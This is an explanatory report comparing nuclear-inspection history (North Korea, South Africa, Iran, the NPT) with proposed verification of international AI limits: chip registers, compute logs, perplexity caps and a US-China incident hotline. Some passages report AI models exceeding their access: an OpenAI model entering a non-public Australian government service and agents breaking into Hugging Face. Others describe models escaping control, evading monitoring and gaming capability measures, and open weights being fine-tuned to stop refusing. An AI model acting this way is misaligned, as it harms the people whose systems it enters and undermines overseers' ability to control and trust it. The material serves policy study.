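North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples from equipment and waste. Some of the plutonium in any batch slowly decays into americium, so the samples showed roughly when North Korea had separated it. They suggested that it had done so several times rather than once. American satellite images also showed two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding waste.

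The IAEA asked to inspect those sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended that decision in June. Inspectors had proved that the declaration was false but could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

South Africa posed the opposite problem, because its government wanted inspectors to believe its account. It dismantled six nuclear weapons, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme two years later. Inspectors had to establish that it had kept no bomb material. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much it should have produced, then compared that with the remaining stock. The figures did not match at first, but more detailed records explained the gap. After about two years, the IAEA found no reason to doubt South Africa's account.

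Accounting for past nuclear activity was difficult even with a cooperative government and complete records. It was much harder in North Korea, which was hiding both its waste and its history.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In response to Iraq and North Korea, governments agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a country's safeguards agreement. Countries that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site they are already inspecting. They can also take dust samples, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium. The protocol is in force in more than 140 countries.

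South Korea's case suggests that the Additional Protocol works. In 2004, months after it took effect there, the government admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium a few years earlier and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. But countries with something to hide can refuse to join, as North Korea and Syria did, so the protocol's good record is partly due to which countries accept it.

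Spies and dissidents have made more of the famous discoveries than inspectors have. An Iranian exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, American, British and French leaders exposed another at Fordow in 2009, and Israel found a secret reactor in Syria in 2007. Inspections have helped less visibly, by making cheating harder. No country is known to have built a weapon from material that inspectors were still checking. Countries that cheat have had to build separate secret facilities, which take years, cost a great deal and give spies more to find.

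### Did detection lead to enforcement?

North Korea's case reached the Security Council in 1993, but China opposed sanctions, and the council only called on North Korea to cooperate. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor, then made a deal in 1994 under which North Korea froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after inspectors caught it. The sanctions that followed have not made it disarm.

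Military force has a mixed record in stopping nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. In 1981 Israel had bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that this attack made Iraq's leaders more determined and led to a larger, secret programme. In early 2003 inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and the inspectors turned out to be right.

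Enforcement of nonproliferation has worked best against countries that depended on the enforcer. North Korea depended on China, but China limited the pressure it applied because it feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to war

Iran's case has tested every part of the system. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, and the council had passed six resolutions by 2010, several imposing sanctions. In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. It agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and enrich it no further than 3.67%. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran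 also applied the Additional Protocol and accepted further monitoring, and in exchange governments lifted many sanctions.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the deal was too weak and would expire too soon. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it started enriching uranium to 60%. Inspections had worked as intended, but they could not preserve the deal after a main party left.

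The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), an American research group, estimated that by late 2024 Iran could produce 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a week or less. It warned that the IAEA might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed inspectors' access.

Inspectors were also still investigating Iran's past nuclear work. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that three undeclared sites were part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had not credibly explained the nuclear material there. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

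Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed on inspection procedures in September, then cancelled that agreement in November.

Sanctions returned in the meantime through a procedure called "snapback". A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, however, the old ones would return 30 days after a participant complained of a serious breach, unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)* records that a proposal to extend the relief by six months then failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Snapback prevented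 a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make Iran obey the restored resolutions or make Russia and China accept them.

Iran and the United States were negotiating again in early 2026. After talks on 26 February, Oman's foreign minister said an agreement was "within our reach". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* cites an official familiar with the negotiations who said Iran was offering to pause enrichment and accept monitoring. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. According to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the strikes seem to have aimed mostly at peripheral nuclear sites.

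A memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June was meant to end the war. It called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived American sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The two sides had 60 days to negotiate a full agreement. The deadline passed on 17 August without an extension (Goodin, *Trump says US won't extend Iran MOU*, 2026). By early September the two countries were attacking each other again. The United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in one week, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan (Associated Press, 2026).

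On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, nearly 15 months after finding it in breach. The board had held back to give Iran more time, according to a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and both can veto action by the council, so the report is unlikely to lead to new penalties.

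### What inspectors can verify in Iran now

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location to the IAEA. From the February 2026 strikes until early June, inspectors entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The June 2025 strikes had left 13 facilities undamaged, so bomb damage alone does not explain the lack of access. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September. It uses Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%, which makes it one of the less worrying sites.

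The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. The IAEA thinks slightly more than 200 kg is in tunnels at Isfahan, enough for nearly five bombs if enriched further. It cannot say where the rest is or how much of the stockpile survived.

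Inspectors have also never seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and they were due to visit the next day, when Israel attacked. The IAEA said in a November report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that satellite images show regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels. Iran might be moving uranium, but outsiders cannot tell.

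Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the American president keeps threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that critics are blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV. Western governments reply that there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and four of them accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's fear is reasonable, since detailed information about its sites would help anyone planning another attack. But its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections, and it has also kept inspectors out of sites that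 nobody bombed.

The strikes wrecked Iran's three known working enrichment plants, so it probably cannot enrich uranium on its former scale. They also left outsiders knowing much less about its stockpile. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) reports that the storage area at Isfahan is too deep for even the largest American conventional bomb to reach, so the United States hit the tunnel entrances. Iran still has its expertise and probably some centrifuges. It may now need longer to build a weapon, but other countries might get less warning if it tried.

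MAIM, the proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, faces a similar problem. A government whose data centres come under attack has good reason to hide the next ones and refuse inspectors, and its rivals would then know less about what it was building.

Leaders elsewhere may also conclude that nuclear weapons protect them better than an agreement. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its ruler. Nobody has attacked North Korea since it tested a nuclear weapon. Both outcomes have other explanations, but a government deciding whether to trust a treaty will notice the two cases.

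### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states ended four weeks of talks in New York without an agreed document, the third failure in a row (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). An important cause was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

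One paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme and another on the safety of a Russian-occupied nuclear power station in Ukraine had already been removed, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognised nuclear powers had also worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. Many countries without nuclear weapons were unhappy with how little remained.

The failure does not change members' legal obligations. They said throughout the conference that they supported the treaty, and inspections continue in most of the world. But countries without nuclear weapons accepted unequal rights partly in return for progress on disarmament, and they have now gone 16 years without an agreed review. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Members will next review the treaty in 2031.

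### What each support contributed

Safeguards have the clearest record. They kept declared material out of weapons, exposed North Korea's false declaration and confirmed South Africa's disarmament. Before the Additional Protocol they were weak at finding undeclared sites, and they still depend on tips from intelligence agencies, which may be wrong or self-interested. Supplier controls probably delayed some programmes, but nobody can measure the delay well. Enforcement stopped weapons programmes in American allies such as Taiwan and South Korea, but mostly failed when a great power protected the accused state.

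It is much harder to say how much each of these contributed to the overall slowdown. The treaty took effect in 1970, the main suppliers published common rules in 1978, and the United States strengthened its sanctions laws in between. A fall in new weapons programmes after the 1970s would fit any of these explanations. Many countries also came under several influences at once. Japan joined the NPT, accepted inspections, relied on American protection and had much trade to lose. South Korea's ratification in 1975 counts as a success for the treaty in one study and for American pressure in another, and both may have contributed.

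The treaty, inspections and outside pressure also depended on each other. The treaty gave inspectors the right to enter South Korea. Their reports gave other governments a reason to apply pressure, and Russia or China could not easily dismiss those reports as an American invention. Without the threat of pressure, a country that inspectors caught cheating would have had little to fear.

An AI treaty would need a similar combination that works faster. Iraq, Libya and North Korea each spent years on their programmes, which gave other governments time to argue, negotiate and change their minds before anyone had a bomb. The IAEA's board took nearly 15 months to report Iran for a breach it had already established. In that time, an AI developer that broke a limit on training could have finished the model and published its weights. Inspectors would have to detect such a breach before or during training,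 and governments would have to agree in advance how to respond.

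## Can limits on AI be checked as nuclear material is?

Nuclear inspectors can watch for bomb-making because a state must obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium before it can build a bomb. To catch a forbidden AI training run in time, inspectors would need to track a similar ingredient that every frontier developer must have and few can make or hide. Most proposals for verification (outside checks that a party is keeping to an agreed limit) focus on advanced AI chips.

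### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power, which chips provide. A developer can copy data and algorithms in minutes and hide them on a disk, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, in one of the works that Hatz reviews, argue that governments can therefore control AI through chips in a way they cannot through data and algorithms. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a few factories. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they need so much space, cooling and electricity.

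### From a register to an investigation

A verification scheme would begin with a register of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how rival governments could build one. Each government declares its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave unrecorded. New chips are added to the register at the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a covert site may be hard to spot and it is increasingly possible to train a model across many small sites.

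Inspectors could also check a chip's location without visiting it. The chip would answer coded messages from servers at known places, and the servers would time its replies. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. Although a cheat could delay a reply, it could not arrive sooner than physics allows. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts it can send the replies from another machine while the chip works elsewhere.

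Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. Each data centre would log every job, including how many chips it used and for how long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes ways to test such a log while protecting the developer's secrets. Power meters show roughly how hard the chips worked, so their readings would contradict an operator who declared chips idle while drawing full power. Devices on the network cables record what data the chips exchange. A verifier can also re-run pieces of a declared job on a separate cluster that both governments trust and compare the results.

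A gap in the log might mean a secret training run, a broken meter or a clerical error, so inspectors would ask for more records, return to the site and interview staff. Employees could report violations through a protected channel. Intelligence agencies, which have found several hidden nuclear sites, would keep looking for undeclared chips.

### A worked example

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, of which perhaps 40%, or 4 × 10¹⁴, are useful in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the banned run would take

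10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

The run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw 140 megawatts throughout, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. Inspectors who came once a month could miss the entire run, so the cameras, meters and logs would have to work between visits.

Losing track of a few chips would matter little, whereas a few kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb. A state that hid 100 H100s would need 79 years to complete the run, but with 10,000 it could finish in under ten months.

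A developer might instead hide the run among declared jobs. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter, so the secret run would make about 32% of the log false. If a verifier re-ran ten randomly chosen pieces of the logged work, all of equal size, and every false piece failed the test, the verifier would have a 98% chance of catching the developer.

Incomplete records are harder to judge. If the verifier can account for 95% of a quarter's chip-days, the remaining 450,000 are about a sixth of what the banned run needs. Seven such quarters would leave enough unexplained chip-days for the whole run, so inspectors would have to add up gaps over time and across sites.

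A stricter limit is much harder to check. A run at the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, 10²⁴ operations, takes only 29,000 chip-days, or 0.3% of the same quarter's total. Ten random checks would catch it 3% of the time, and a verifier would need about 930 checks for a 95% chance of doing so.

### Better algorithms and scattered sites

Governments may have to keep lowering the limit to maintain the same protection. If methods keep improving tenfold a year, then in two years 1,000 chips could do in 29 days what 100,000 chips do in that time today. The 1,000 chips would draw 1.4 megawatts, which a factory or a large office building might use.

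A training limit of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The treaty in the example would have allowed most of the company's models that year. The US government judged two of the company's models too dangerous to export in the same year.

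A state could spread the work over several sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could together finish the run in 29 days, and each would perform only a twentieth of the banned number of operations and draw about 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to cheat would train this way, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Chips training a model at scattered sites must exchange updates, however, and inspectors could restrict that exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Suppose each group could send out one megabyte a second, which is ample for text answers to customers. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is two terabytes and would take 23 days to send. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would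 cut this to under six hours, so inspectors would have to allow for such techniques when setting the cap.

### What could start now

Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that most other verification methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect a determined state to get around the verification devices until researchers have made substantial progress.

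| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Could start now | Miss chips that nobody declared |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Could start with little preparation | Depend on who knows and whether they stay loyal |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Hard to prove findings to other countries |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing technology | Compression may get around them |
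| Power sensors and re-running of jobs | Needs research | Need a cluster that both sides trust |
| Network devices | Need research and new equipment | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | Basic versions are common | Buyers may distrust the chipmaker |

Scher and Thiergart are most hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records what the chip does and can control which other chips it works with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it to millions of chips would take longer.

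The price is harder to estimate because nobody has built most of the equipment. If an H100 costs roughly $30,000, then 100,000 of them cost $3 billion, and a device that added 2% to the price of each chip would cost $60 million for the site. A frontier developer could afford that. Distrust may be a bigger obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A government with such suspicions will not want an American chip monitoring its laboratories, so Baker and colleagues favour equipment that both sides have examined.

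Several imperfect methods can together make cheating risky. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people and three on devices. If each layer had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, the three that rely on people would together have a 78% chance, and all six would have a 95% chance. In practice, the layers would be less independent than this calculation assumes, since a state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

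### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall by a factor of ten every year, which makes a threshold for chips much less stable than one for nuclear material. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and does not fall at that rate.

Scholars whose work Hatz reviews point to other differences. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of a model's weights. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. After Hiroshima, no government doubted what the bomb could do, but governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

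AI also has many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, and its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel that would make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware or a watermark that others can check. This might help with weapons, but a civilian model can also escape its operators or help a criminal.

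Hatz thinks the comparison still has some value because these differences show which nuclear methods would fail if governments copied them. Mauricio Baker, who also led the RAND paper, argues in one of the reviewed works that AI could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear arms if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early enough. That is plausible for large training runs, but much less so once a model's weights are public, because counting chips no longer shows who has the model.

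### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Developers could limit how capable a model is instead of how much computing power goes into it. Better algorithms would then bring a developer to the limit sooner instead of helping the developer avoid it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed measuring capability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous collection of writing.

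A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

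Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

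They would have to settle these questions quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's scores for the evaluation organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one.

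Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on this one.

The measure misses what a model learns after pretraining, when developers reward it for solving problems (reinforcement learning). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic rated their overall capability at 127 and 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, but Anthropic rated it 137 and o3 149, so a limit based on this measure could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that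 they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came after pretraining.

Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily make a model's score worse without making the model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a highly capable model built never to use the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on normal text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to reveal abilities the developer has hidden.

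Scores can be misleading even when nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 180, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their averages per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing both totals by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

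Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already suggested combining perplexity with other measurements, so the two agree more than they appear to.

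Researchers could also keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that later broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could advance very quickly. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay buys time, and developers could improve the rules later.

An inspector enforcing such a limit between countries would also need to know that a developer had handed over its best model. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November that the company has not released, and 机器之心 reports that the last of them is markedly more capable than the best public one. Anthropic disclosed these models voluntarily. A state could cheat by submitting an old model for testing and keeping a better one secret, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips. Secure hardware could let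 them test a model without seeing its weights, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a well-resourced state.

### What inspectors could not see

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. This includes training most frontier models and running them for very large numbers of people. The United States and China also have most reason to fear each other's secret projects at this scale. A chip register would also help if an AI system copied itself abroad, because it would show which data centres could run many copies and whom to call.

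Inspectors could detect almost no misuse of models that are already public. Eight H100s running for a week perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations, a fifty-thousandth of the limit in the example. That can be enough to train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and using the model to attack a hospital may take even less. Inspectors could find such work only by monitoring a large share of the world's ordinary computers, which few governments would accept, and stolen weights would be no easier to find.

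Even if inspectors could confirm that everyone was obeying a limit, the limit might not make anyone safer. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations does not prove that it is harmless. A model small enough to be legal might still help somebody make a biological weapon. Governments could require safety tests as well as a ceiling on training, but the testers would have to know which dangerous abilities to look for.

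## Will the United States and China warn each other and accept limits?

Inspectors can check limits on AI only where governments let them in. The United States and China own most of the chips that inspectors would need to count, and neither has offered the other access. Their talks in 2026 were mostly about a hotline for warning each other of serious AI incidents, a much smaller step than allowing inspections.

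### The talks of 2026

In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Xi Jinping was due at the White House four days later. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China has persistently wanted to reopen that issue.

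China's written account listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal. Its commerce ministry later said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of these trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But officials from both countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

The Washington summit ended on 25 September with agreements on a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, according to the White House announcement reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the same two agreements but said the next round would be in November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super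 intelligence". According to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term, and it kept writing "artificial intelligence".

The two presidents sounded further apart than their statements did. On the morning of their meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). China's foreign ministry then said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). The White House, which opposes global regulation of AI, said the dialogue must not move in that direction.

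Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

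No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments both stated in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise Bessent described is much broader, and so far only the American side has affirmed it.

The AI dialogue due in November has produced no public result. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting since. Officials may have met privately or may count the Shenzhen summit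 as the dialogue.

### What an alert would contain

Neither government has said what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what a country must do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Neither has published a response time.

In September Bessent described the trigger as incidents that affect national security, and in November as serious incidents involving a country's own models. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese online shop, the incident would involve an American model but might not affect national security. If Chinese spies used an open-weight American model to attack a power grid, the attack would affect national security, but the American government might not know about it.

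Response time matters as much. The hypothetical WeChat worm in the earlier calculation reached every account in just over five hours. A warning held overnight for a minister's approval would arrive too late to stop the worm. The channel would need staff around the clock who were allowed to send a first message before anyone knew exactly what had happened.

A warning line between two governments also leaves out other countries. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American duty to warn China would not have required anyone to warn Australia, which would need either its own arrangement or a rule that the two powers pass warnings on to other countries.

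### Reasons to use the line

Both countries have companies that could lose control of an AI agent, and both have banks and hospitals that criminals want to rob or extort. The two countries also depend on each other's software and models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on closed American models stopped its security team from using them for defence. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council in September that the team had turned to an open-weight Chinese model instead.

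The line would cost very little because it needs just a few officials, translators and secure equipment, and neither country would have to give up any chips or models. Leading American developers also want something like it. At the same Security Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that governments start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system.

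A warning could also prevent a war over an accident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A warning helps less if an attacker could easily fake one. Suppose foreign AI agents break into a power grid, and the victim's government thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that a country that had an accident would send a warning 80% of the time, while an attacker would falsely claim an accident 40% of the time. A warning then raises the chance that the break-in was an accident from 50% to only 67%.

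If a warning had to include the agents' logs and a way to stop them, attackers might send one only 5% of the time. Receiving a warning would then raise the estimated chance that the incident was an accident to 94%, while receiving none would lower it to 17%. A government that failed to use a trusted line after a real accident could therefore be in more danger than if the line had never existed. This is a good reason to agree on what an alert must contain before relying on the line.

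### Reasons to stay silent

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Asked the same day about the declaration that the United States had signed with nine partners, China's foreign ministry criticised closed and exclusive circles in AI (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips remained unresolved after the meeting.

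Chip controls are stronger evidence against an agreement on limits than against warnings. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the two superpowers still kept a hotline. But a limit on AI would determine which country stays ahead, and Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

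Fear of revealing weakness threatens the channel more directly. A government that reports an escaped AI system admits that one of its laboratories lost control of it, and may show its rival what the system can do and which defences failed. The rival could respond with sanctions or, if it believed in deterrence by sabotage, treat the warning as a reason to attack the laboratory. These fears would be strongest in a serious incident, when the other country would most need the warning.

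The channel would also be of little use against deliberate attacks, because a government that sponsors hackers will not warn their targets. At most, the victim could use it to complain and ask for the attack to stop.

### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened that August. It used teleprinters because speech was harder to translate and easier to mishear. The agreement specified the cable route and a backup radio link, and required each side to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Operators tested the line every hour.

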